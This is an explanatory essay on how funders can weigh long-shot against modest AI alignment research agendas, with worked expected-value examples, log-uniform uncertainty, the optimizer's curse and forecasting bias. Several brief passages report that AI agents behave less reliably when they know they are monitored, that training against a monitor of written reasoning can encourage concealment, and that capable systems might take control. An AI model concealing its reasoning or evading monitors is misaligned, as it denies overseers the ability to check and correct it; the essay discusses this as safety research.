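# Long-shot and modest alignment research agendas: choosing between them when the chance of success is deeply uncertain

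## Two kinds of alignment research and how their value is reckoned

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers or users intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern back at least to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. This is harder with modern systems because developers train a neural network instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the network's outputs score well, but good scores do not determine how it will behave in situations that training never covered. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, describes the difficulty as understanding or controlling what such systems are "trying" to do.

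The word "alignment" covers several aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three: getting systems to carry out tasks reliably, keeping deployed systems from worsening social ills, and preventing very capable systems from pursuing their own objectives and taking control from people. Only the third bears directly on catastrophe, which here means misaligned AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

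An alignment agenda is a sustained research programme meant to make advanced AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Arb Research surveys the field every year. Its third survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), sorts about 800 links into agendas and gives most agendas a "theory of change", the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer. Funders cannot pay for every agenda on the list, and a researcher can pursue only a few in a career.

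Some agendas would remove much of the danger if they worked, but probably will not work. These are long shots: a low chance of success and a large payoff. Current examples include:

- ARC's own programme, which *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by its executive director, presents as a search for explanations of how a network's internal arithmetic produces its behaviour, and a way to use them to detect and correct misalignment.
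- Guaranteed-safe AI, in which an AI system produces outputs with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification.
- Ambitious mechanistic interpretability, whose goal, according to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, is to understand fully how neural networks work (some researchers have left that goal for more practical ones).

Modest agendas have a high chance of success and a small payoff. Three from the Arb survey:

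- Chain-of-thought monitoring: a person or a second AI reads the reasoning that a model writes out on the way to its answer, and looks for signs of deception.
- Inoculation prompting: developers deliberately prompt mild misbehaviour during training, so that a model that misbehaves slightly does not become inclined to misbehave in every other way too.
- Activation steering: engineers alter a model's internal signals while it runs, to push its output towards the behaviour they want. The survey describes this as "one more layer of defence".

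Arb Research attaches no odds or payoffs to any of these agendas, so they are sorted here by what each aims to do, and people who work on them might dispute the sorting. "Modest" describes a single agenda, not the whole body of work it belongs to. *Returning to ARC* offers a guess of 20–30% for the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If that guess is right, these methods will more likely than not hold until then, and a good part of the hope rests on the combined effect of dozens of small contributions.

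### Success probability times payoff

To compare the two kinds, a funder needs a common measure. The usual one is the expected fall in the probability of catastrophe. Let *p* be an agenda's success probability, the chance that it reaches its stated research goal in time for developers to use the result. Let *v* be its payoff, the number of percentage points by which success would lower the probability of catastrophe. With probability *p* the risk falls by *v*, and with probability 1 − *p* it stays where it was. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

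expected risk reduction = *p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *v*.

Counting failure as zero is a simplification, because a failed agenda can leave useful partial results and an agenda can also do damage. Jha and colleagues give the example of research that makes a model less likely to state falsehoods confidently. This makes the model more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may object because greater reliability also makes a hostile system more competent. The formula also treats success as all or nothing. Neither simplification matters much for understanding the comparison, but a funder assessing a real proposal would want to account for partial results, possible harm and degrees of success.

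Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of catastrophe is 20% and a funder can spend the same budget on either of two agendas. Modest agenda M has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk, or 0.2 percentage points, so its expected risk reduction is 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 points. Long shot L would remove 80% of the risk, or 16 points, if it succeeded, but its success probability *p* is unknown.

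A long shot's break-even probability is the success probability at which its expected risk reduction equals that of the modest agenda it competes with. L breaks even with M when *p* × 16 = 0.12, so *p* = 0.12 / 16 = 0.0075, or 0.75%. L has a higher expected value than M if *p* is above 0.75% and a lower one if *p* is below it.

| L's success probability (invented) | L's expected risk reduction | Relative to M's 0.12 points |
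|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 points | about 13 times |
| 1% | 0.16 points | a third more |
| 0.75% | 0.12 points | equal |
| 0.1% | 0.016 points | about 13% |
| 0.01% | 0.0016 points | about 1.3% |

The 20% risk of catastrophe does not affect the break-even figure. Both payoffs are shares of that risk, so it cancels, leaving 0.60 × 1% / 80%, which is again 0.75%. People who put the risk at 50% and at 5% disagree about how much either agenda is worth, but they should agree on which is worth more, provided they accept the other numbers. If it succeeded, L would remove eighty times as much risk as M would, so the two have equal expected value when L is one-eightieth as likely to succeed.

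At the break-even point, L and M offer the same expected risk reduction, but M delivers its small benefit more often than not, while L delivers nothing in 9,925 cases out of 10,000. Much of the disagreement among people who study such choices is about whether a funder should therefore value the two equally.

*Returning to ARC* gives real estimates of the same kind. It puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete at about 10%. It also estimates that the next few years of work, including some smaller benefits, would cut risk by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%, or 0.4 percentage points. Dividing 0.4 by 10% suggests that success would cut risk by at most 4 points, which seems small given the essay's claim that it would cut takeover risk "by a lot". The 0.4 probably counts only the difference that ARC's work makes, since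 some of the 10% might come about anyway if others did the work or ARC did it later. These estimates are the personal judgments of ARC's head, in an essay that is also recruiting staff, and the essay does not show how they were reached. Even so, 10% is more than thirteen times the break-even probability in the invented example.

### Bold bets and work that is ready sooner

The case for long shots usually begins with the possibility that everything else fails. *Returning to ARC* argues that if existing methods break down, efforts to slow AI development will probably gain months or years rather than decades. It expects that period to be chaotic, with researchers short of attention and unsure which AI-written advice to trust, so it recommends doing some of the hard thinking in advance. It calls this "a gamble" but argues that if every safety project of similar size were as promising, some of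 them would succeed.

Alignment researchers know this argument well enough to have parodied it. *AI Safety via Luck* calls for "high-variance, low-probability-high-yield ideas" and recommends hiring lottery winners and using psychic mediums to consult dead scientists. The parody has a point, because anyone can attach an enormous payoff to an idea, and in the formula a large *v* makes up for a small *p*. ARC's programme differs from these proposals because it has some account of how the work could reach its goal, and that account bears only on *p*.

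In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind lean towards incremental work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They grant that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, "but it is unclear that they will be ready in time". They find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on "anytime" measures, which developers could add quickly to the way they already train and run models. In terms of the formula, this is a reason to give the approaches with stronger guarantees a low *p*, because a method that arrives too late counts as a failure. It is no reason to think that those guarantees would be worth little if they did arrive.

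The two camps disagree less than this suggests. A note to *Returning to ARC* concedes that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" left for fundamentally new methods. The remaining disagreement is about where the next researcher or million dollars should go, and that decision depends heavily on the estimate of *p*.

### What "likely to succeed" can mean

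People who call an agenda likely to succeed may mean that its researchers will publish results, that they will reach their research goal, or that their work will avert the catastrophe. These probabilities can differ greatly, as they do for ARC's programme.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) already has results, so its agenda has succeeded in the first sense. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's explanation of the programme, describes an algorithm that uses a simple neural network's weights to estimate the network's average output on random inputs. The algorithm is more efficient than running the network many times and averaging the outputs.

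The research goal is much further off. ARC wants to estimate how often a powerful AI would behave catastrophically, including in ways that never show up in testing, and then to train the AI until that estimate is acceptably small. The same researcher says this would need four ingredients and lists a fifth as optional. The first is estimators like the one just described, for a wide range of networks. The second is a way to spot structure as training adds it to a network, and the researcher reports that ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC has spent very little time on the third, coping with real-world data, and little recently on the fourth, deciding what the AI should be aligned to. The optional ingredient is a tool for telling whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons, and the researcher cannot yet say how it would work.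 An agenda can produce papers steadily and have a 10% chance of reaching its goal.

Reaching the goal does not guarantee safety either. Großmann argues that success at one level does not carry over to the next, so systems that are each aligned can still produce harmful outcomes together, through competition and their effects on institutions. Shah and colleagues set aside "structural" risks on similar grounds, because no change to a single system's alignment would have prevented those harms. A developer in a hurry might also not use the method. Großmann goes further and calls the whole aim of alignment misguided, but a funder can reject that conclusion and still accept that solving a research problem does not by itself avert a catastrophe.

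In the formula, *p* is the chance of reaching the research goal in time. The payoff *v* accounts for the gap between reaching that goal and achieving safety, so it should already be smaller if developers might ignore the method or the danger might come from elsewhere. Setting *p* to the chance of averting catastrophe would count those obstacles twice. The opposite mistake is to treat *p* as the chance of publishing, which overstates the value of modest agendas in particular because they produce papers quickly. Suppose that in the invented example M's 60% were the chance of a successful paper, and that only half of such methods went on to work in the systems that matter. M's real success probability would be 30%, its expected risk reduction 0.06 points, and L's break-even probability 0.375%. Publication also affects which agendas a funder hears about. Arb Research says its survey tries to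 include early, hard-to-explain ideas but mostly ends up with problems on which people can already write papers.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but does know the odds, and so can calculate the expected value of a bet by multiplication. This is ordinary risk. If everyone agreed that L's success probability was 2%, the funder in the invented example would be in the same position and would probably lose, but would know what the bet was worth.

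The chance that a long-shot alignment agenda will succeed is deeply uncertain, meaning that a decision-maker can defend only a range or set of probabilities for it, not a single one. No one has yet aligned a broadly superhuman system, so there are no past successes and failures to count. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which researchers have to prepare their defences before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that make those defences necessary. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on how difficult the problem is, and cites the AI developer Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible". An agenda's chance of success depends partly on that difficulty, so it is uncertain too.

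The success probability of a modest agenda is also uncertain, because researchers can test a monitoring method on today's models but not yet on the models they are worried about. But plausible estimates vary by a smaller factor for a modest agenda than for a long shot. If M's success probability in the invented example could be anything from 30% to 90%, the break-even probability for L ranges from 0.375% to about 1.1%, a factor of three. One informed person might put L's own success probability at 10% and another at 0.01%, a factor of a thousand.

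The choice is hard when the range of defensible estimates of *p* includes the break-even probability, as the range from 0.01% to 10% does. At 10%, L is worth about thirteen times as much as M, and at 0.01% it is worth about a seventy-fifth as much. Even a wide range would cause no difficulty if it lay entirely on one side of the break-even probability. L would be better if every estimate were between 2% and 10%, and M would be better if every estimate were below 0.5%, so in either case the funder would not need to know which estimate was right. Averaging over the range would produce a single figure again, but only for someone prepared to say how much weight each estimate deserves.

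## How an uncertain chance of success decides the expected value

Suppose the funder in the invented example is willing to give those weights, and puts half on a 10% chance that long shot L succeeds and half on a 0.01% chance. L's overall chance of success is then the average of the two, about 5%. The same is true of a bag of lottery tickets in which half have a 10% chance of winning a prize and half have a 0.01% chance. If 10,000 people each draw a ticket, about 500 will win, so each person has about a 5% chance before drawing, even though no single ticket has that chance.

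The calculation is the same for any number of possible values. Provided that the payoff *v* does not depend on *p*,

expected risk reduction = (mean of *p*) × *v*.

Two funders with the same mean should therefore put the same expected value on L, even if one is sure of the figure and the other has only a wide range. The width still matters, because it affects where the mean falls.

### Most of the mean comes from the top of the range

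Now suppose L's *p* has a log-uniform distribution between 0.001% and 10%, which makes every factor of ten in that range equally likely. For example, *p* is as likely to fall between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 1% and 10%. This suits someone who cannot tell even roughly how small the chance is. Spreading belief evenly over *p* itself would be a much stronger claim, and hard to justify for a quantity nobody understands. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay on humanity's long-run prospects, points out that an even spread from 0 to 100% makes a probability below one in 10,000 about a thousand times less plausible than one between 45% and 55%.

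A log-uniform distribution from *a* to *b* has

mean = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*) and median = √(*a* × *b*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the median is the value that *p* is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Here *b* is 10,000 times *a*, and ln(10,000) is about 9.21, so the mean is 9.999% / 9.21, or about 1.09%. The median is only 0.1%. Multiplying the mean by L's payoff of 16 points gives an expected risk reduction of 0.174 points, against 0.12 for modest agenda M. L wins, although *p* is above the break-even probability of 0.75% in only about 28% of the distribution.

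| Band of *p* (invented) | Weight | Average *p* in the band | Share of the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 25% | 0.0039% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 25% | 0.039% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 25% | 0.39% | 9% |
| 1% to 10% | 25% | 3.9% | 90% |

The bands have equal weight, but the average in each is ten times the average in the band below, so the top band supplies 90% of the mean. Setting *p* to zero everywhere below 1% would reduce the mean only to 0.98%, and L would still have the higher expected value. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how plausible a figure of several per cent is, and hardly at all on whether a pessimist's figure for L is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

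Changes near the top therefore reverse the result easily:

| The funder's beliefs about *p* (invented) | Mean of *p* | L's expected risk reduction | Better agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.001% to 10% | 1.09% | 0.174 points | L |
| Lower limit cut to 0.0001% | 0.87% | 0.139 points | L |
| Upper limit cut to 1% | 0.145% | 0.023 points | M |
| Weight on the top band cut from a quarter to a seventh | 0.68% | 0.109 points | M |
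| Half the weight on the goal being impossible | 0.54% | 0.087 points | M |

Cutting the upper limit from 10% to about 6.6% makes L and M equal in expected value. The funder would have to divide the lower limit by about sixty to get the same effect. I doubt that anyone can tell whether the upper limit should be 10% or 6.6%.

The formula also assumed that the payoff does not depend on *p*, which may well be false. L is most likely to work if alignment is easier than people fear, and in that case someone else may solve alignment anyway. If L's payoff in the top band is 8 points instead of 16, its expected risk reduction falls from 0.174 to 0.096 points, below M's 0.12. M would still be worth more than L, at 0.105 points, if its own payoff in that band were also halved. The probability of catastrophe cancelled out of the original break-even calculation, but it does not cancel here, because the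 danger is smallest in the cases where L is most likely to work.

### Why estimates spread over so many factors of ten

Most agendas need several things to go right, and the chance of success, *p*, is the product of their chances. ARC's programme, for instance, needs four ingredients, and its researchers have barely begun on some of them. If each of four chances is uncertain by a factor of ten, the product can be uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

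*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) worked through the consequences for a different question, why people see no sign of other civilisations among so many stars. The usual estimate multiplies factors such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of habitable planets with life. The paper's simplified version has nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives every star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and has practically no chance of being empty. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty about 21% of the time.

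Multiplying the midpoints gave the right average, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, but it gave a badly wrong estimate of how often the galaxy would be empty. A funder who wants only the mean can therefore safely multiply single estimates, provided that each estimate is a mean and the factors are independent.

The second condition makes a large difference in the invented example. Suppose that L has four steps, and that the chance of each, once the earlier steps have succeeded, is log-uniform between 5.6% and 56%. If the steps are all easy or all hard together, *p* runs from 0.001% to 10% as before, with a mean of 1.09%. If their difficulties are independent, the mean is only 0.23%, and L is worth 0.037 points, less than a third of what M is worth. The median is 0.1% either way. A high *p* requires all four steps to be easy, which is rare unless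 their difficulties have a common cause. The overall difficulty of alignment could be such a cause, so some correlation is likely, but anyone who uses a log-uniform *p* over the full range is assuming a perfect one.

Multiplication may also explain why a small share of research has most of the impact. Research depends on time, skill, collaborators and the choice of problem, and a near-zero value for any of these can make the others almost worthless, as it would in a product. Multiplying several independent quantities tends to produce a heavy tail, where a few very large values make up much of the total, whereas adding them tends to produce a bell curve, where extreme values are rare.

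As expected, a few papers receive most of the citations. Among 5,155 papers published in 2016 at major conferences in machine learning and neighbouring fields, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations, and the bottom half received 2.8%. Luck accounts for some of this, since a successful first paper brings better jobs, better students and more readers. Among researchers who began publishing as lead authors at these conferences in 2015, citations to their 2016–17 papers correlated with citations to their 2018–20 papers at 0.55 on a logarithmic scale. Either lasting ability or early fame would produce that correlation.

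If reductions in catastrophic risk are distributed like citations, with a few projects accounting for much of the total, the average project is worth far more than the typical one, and a funder who judged a field by its typical paper would undervalue it. Citations measure influence on other researchers, though, and nobody can count averted catastrophes the same way. A heavy tail is also no special reason to favor long shots, because an incremental project with quick feedback can end up in the tail too. Residual connections, which let signals skip over layers of a neural network, came out of ordinary work on image classification and proved useful for many other kinds of data.

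### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the chance of solving a problem when almost nothing is known about it. The method is meant for one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old question about prime numbers. In his model, each problem has a difficulty *D*, the total resources needed to solve it, and spending less than *D* achieves nothing. As a rough test of ignorance, he suggests checking that no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than 30% likely.

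Beliefs that pass this test form a broad, smooth curve when plotted against the logarithm of *D*. Cotton-Barratt approximates the curve with a log-uniform distribution between *x*, the least that could plausibly be enough, and *y*, the most that might be needed. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is then

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

so every doubling of total spending adds the same amount to the chance. If researchers have already spent *z* and failed, difficulties below *z* drop out, and the chance that the next doubling solves the problem is ln 2 / ln(*y*/*z*). For a problem that might need up to 10,000 times what people have spent so far, this comes to 0.69 / 9.21, or 7.5%. Even if it might need ten billion times as much, the chance is 3%.

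These figures are high compared with L's break-even probability of 0.75%. On this model, giving a large new effort a one in 10,000 chance of success requires positive evidence that the problem is extremely hard, not just uncertainty about how hard it is. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* applies similar reasoning to problems in general, except those that may be unsolvable in theory, such as teleportation.

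The model is less encouraging for a single funder, because the 7.5% chance comes from doubling everything anyone has spent on the problem. A grant that adds 1% to the total has about a 0.11% chance, well below what L needs. Alignment research also has a deadline, and may run out of time before total spending has doubled often enough. Cotton-Barratt notes that people often know more than the model assumes; for example, nobody thinks that another $100 will solve fusion today. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* also discusses a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, for the difficulty of problems, and one reader asked why difficulty should follow it. The same question applies to the log-uniform version, which Cotton-Barratt defends as a convenient approximation.

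Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, used the model to estimate benefit per dollar. The progress that extra money buys depends on *q* / ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is past spending and *q* is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending reaches *y*. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed at annual spending of $5 billion, annual benefits of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold, which gave about $22 of benefit per dollar. Because of the logarithm, raising *y* from 10,000 times past spending to 100 million times only halves the estimate. Errors in *q* matter more, since the estimate is proportional to *q*.

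Wide uncertainty about the chance of success can also reduce the effect of extra effort, even if the mean stays the same. Forethought gives the example of lobbying for a bill that has even odds of passing. Lobbying is more useful if the council members are undecided than if the mayor has already settled the matter and the lobbyist doesn't know which way. In the essay's model, a small effort changes a probability *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), so it has the most effect near 50% and the least near 0 or 100%. With mean *m*, the average effect is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *p*. Forethought estimates that wide uncertainty removes about 60% of the effect for its own subject, the chance that a surviving humanity reaches a mostly great future. The same formula removes only about 4% for L's invented log-uniform distribution, which has no weight near certain success. For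 a long shot like L, the mean is therefore a good guide even to the value of a small extra effort.

### When the goal may be impossible

A log-uniform distribution leaves out the possibility that the goal is unreachable. If the funder gives that possibility a probability of 50% and spreads the rest as before, the mean chance of success halves to 0.54% and M has the higher expected value. The two agendas have equal expected value when that probability is about 31%.

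A 50% chance that L is impossible only halves its expected value, while lowering the upper limit on its chance of success from 10% to 1% divides it by more than seven. A funder who thinks L is probably impossible could still prefer it if it were promising enough in the cases where it is possible.

One reason to take impossibility seriously is Großmann's claim that alignment is "not solvable", by which he means that nobody can generally guarantee that a complex AI system will meet its target across open-ended conditions of use. His evidence includes a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal on checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. This check is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. For architectures that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable, so no general method can exist. Großmann adds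 that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

The effect on *p* depends on an agenda's stated goal. If the goal is a procedure that can certify any AI system in any situation, *p* should be close to zero. ARC's goal is less affected, because estimating how often one trained network would behave catastrophically requires neither a method for every possible network nor a proof. Guaranteed-safe AI is in between. Großmann accepts it as a different route to safety, but objects that its guarantees hold only if the specification and the model of the world behind them are good enough. If researchers could produce the guarantees but the world model was often wrong, the agenda would reach its goal but achieve less, which lowers *v* without changing *p*.

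Großmann's argument also counts against modest agendas. He cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know that someone is watching, and that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can encourage concealment. If his argument halved the expected value of both L and M, their ranking would stay the same. It favours M only if it counts more heavily against L, which is plausible if L needs a general guarantee but much less so otherwise.

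### The case for using the median

A funder might reasonably object to averaging over the possible success probabilities. L's median success probability is 0.1%, far below break-even, and M is the better agenda across 72% of the distribution. The funder could ask why the choice should depend on a minority of optimistic possibilities, most of which will turn out to be false.

Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, makes a similar complaint about estimates of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The essay's headline estimate of the risk is 1.6%, whereas the mean of the same distribution is about 9.7%. Bates prefers to show the whole distribution.

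The complaint is right for some questions. Sandberg and colleagues took published estimates of each factor in the civilisations calculation and recombined them at random. The number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100. In 30% of cases it was below one. Someone who wants to know whether humanity is alone learns very little from the mean. But the funder is asking how much risk L can be expected to remove, which depends on the size of the good cases as well as their number.

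If 1,000 separate agendas like L each had a success probability drawn from the invented distribution, about eleven would succeed, but an estimate based on the median would be one. Nearly all the successes would come from the 250 or so agendas in the top band, which a funder working from the median would ignore. The median also gives absurd results when a goal may be impossible. An agenda with a 60% chance of being impossible and a 40% chance of being certain to work has a median success probability of zero, even though its overall chance of success is 40%.

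Some people prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* values together and takes the *n*th root. For a log-uniform distribution it equals the median, so it would also give L a 0.1% chance. In a comment on *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a reader tests it with two coins. A fair coin decides whether a second coin will have a 99% or a 1% chance of heads. The second coin's overall chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two do not add up to 100%.

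Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities fixes that example, giving 50%, but still fails on the bag of lottery tickets. For an equal mix of tickets with 10% and 0.01% chances of winning, it gives about 0.33%, or 33 prizes in 10,000 draws, when the expected number is about 500.

The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the numbers are different people's opinions. Suppose nine experts put L's success probability at 0.01% and one puts it at 10%. The ordinary average is 1.01%, so a single expert's estimate is enough to put L ahead of M. The geometric mean of the odds is about 0.02%, which puts M well ahead. Whether the outlier deserves a tenth of the weight depends on that expert's reliability, and high estimates may be biased. A funder with doubts can give the outlier less weight and then take the ordinary average. Always using the geometric mean would also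 discount an outlier who had good evidence.

The objection still holds as a concern about inputs, because the mean depends on the top of the distribution, where the evidence is weakest. The median is much less sensitive. Cutting L's upper limit from 10% to 6.6% removes its whole advantage over M but only lowers the median from 0.1% to 0.08%. A funder who distrusts every set of weights may want a decision rule that doesn't use averaging. A funder who accepts averaging would benefit most from investigating whether there is a good case for a success probability of several per cent.

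## Why reported chances of success mislead

A funder who wants to know whether there is a good case for putting an agenda's chance of success at several per cent will usually ask people who understand the work. Many people cannot reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so their answer may depend on how the funder asks. A funder who backs the agenda with the highest of many estimates will also tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, even if the people who gave the estimates are unbiased.

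### Asking for a small probability

Evidence on how people answer such questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction. From June to October 2022, FRI ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). FRI also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific, and their answers were much like those of the experts and superforecasters.

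FRI then asked the same members of the public again, but first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Public, first survey | Public, "1 in X" after examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
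|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 3% | 0.38% |

The public's estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. FRI changed the answer format and supplied the examples at the same time, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, describes a further test that left out the least likely examples. Several people turned out to be choosing the lowest number on offer. Karger says they may have been badly miscalibrated, or may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. He also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of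 extinction at about 15%.

This matters for long shot L in the invented example because its break-even probability is 0.75%. Someone who answers in whole percentages can't give a number between 0 and 1%, and 1% is enough to put L ahead of modest agenda M. The same person, asked for "1 in X", might say one in a thousand, which puts L far behind. If they only mean "very unlikely" by either answer, which agenda gets funded depends on the format of the question.

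Experts may be less easily swayed, but as of September 2024, FRI had not tried the second format on them or on superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could be tens of thousands of times smaller and still matter here, because a factor of ten is enough to take L from 1% to 0.1%.

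Experts' estimates of small probabilities also tend to be too high. Morris notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, as a funder does when asking an expert about L. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a related "end-of-scale effect". If L's true chance is 0.1%, an answer can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by several points, so careless answers will be too high on average, however many experts the funder asks.

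Asking for a range may not help much either. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), one of the earliest writers on risks from AI, describes a method in which an interviewer gets a 98% confidence interval by asking an expert for a lower and an upper bound, each of which the expert is 99% sure of. He considers this method extremely prone to human error, although it looks sensible and a well-known 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety used it. Such errors matter for L because the result of the log-uniform calculation depended almost entirely on the upper bound.

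Still, some people can handle small probabilities when they get practice and feedback. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports a study of geopolitical forecasting in which forecasts lost accuracy when they were expressed in words, or in only a few broad categories, instead of numbers. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author of the study, told the museum that precision helped especially with very rare events such as mass atrocities. But geopolitical questions are answered within months or years, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes, and nobody has had that kind of feedback on whether alignment agendas reach their goals. FRI has been testing different ways of asking people for small probabilities, using questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge. Karger said in 2024 that some ways seemed to produce more accurate forecasts, but he had data from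 only a few hundred people.

Low estimates can be wrong too. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* dates that finding to September 2025. Some shortfall is expected, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives less than 100% to many things that happen. But the gap between the groups is a reason not to assume that the more sceptical estimate is better. The implications for L are unclear. Outsiders may also underrate surprising research successes, but if AI is advancing faster than forecasters expected, L has less time to succeed.

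### The optimizer's curse

Even if the funder could remove all these biases, so that each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, picking the highest would still lead to disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The optimizer's curse*, which gave the effect its name.

The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options that are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options the average disappointment is 1.54, and with thirty, according to the paper, it is about 2.

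*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds *its* true value. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's gap averages zero, so the chosen option's gap averages zero or more.

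The effect can be very large for long shots because their estimates can be wrong by factors of ten. If thirty long shots each have a 0.1% chance of success, and each advocate's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the highest estimate will typically be about 100 times too high, or about 10%. So if a funder talks to thirty advocates and the most optimistic one says 10%, that is roughly what the funder should expect to hear even if every one of those agendas is worse than M.

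The bias shrinks when the options' true values differ more. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Smith and Winkler published these figures in a 2007 correction after finding an error in their simulation; their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. Shared errors also reduce the bias. If every agenda's estimate is too high because everyone underrates the difficulty of alignment, that error does not help any one agenda rank first.

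In a 2026 post also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that when a chosen option disappoints, the estimate of its value was wrong, but the decision may still have been right. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the options are otherwise alike, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

Estimates for L can be wrong by a much larger factor than estimates for M. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, who found that when reliability varies enough between options, an extreme result can be a sign of unreliability and the top-ranked option can predictably be the wrong one. The commenter suspects that this applies when comparing AI safety research with giving cash to poor people. It seems at least as likely to apply when comparing a speculative alignment agenda with a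 well-understood one.

### Correcting an advocate's estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the funder would have believed without it. For success probabilities this is easiest on a logarithmic scale. Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of *p*, so that each factor of ten counts as one unit. Among comparable agendas, *x* follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. The advocate's estimate on the same scale is *y*, which equals *x* plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*. Bayes' rule then gives a new normal distribution for *x*, with

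mean = *μ* + *w*(*y* − *μ*) and variance = *wσ*², where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

The weight *w* is the fraction of the way the funder should move from the prior to the advocate's estimate. It is small when the advocate's likely error is large compared with the real differences between agendas.

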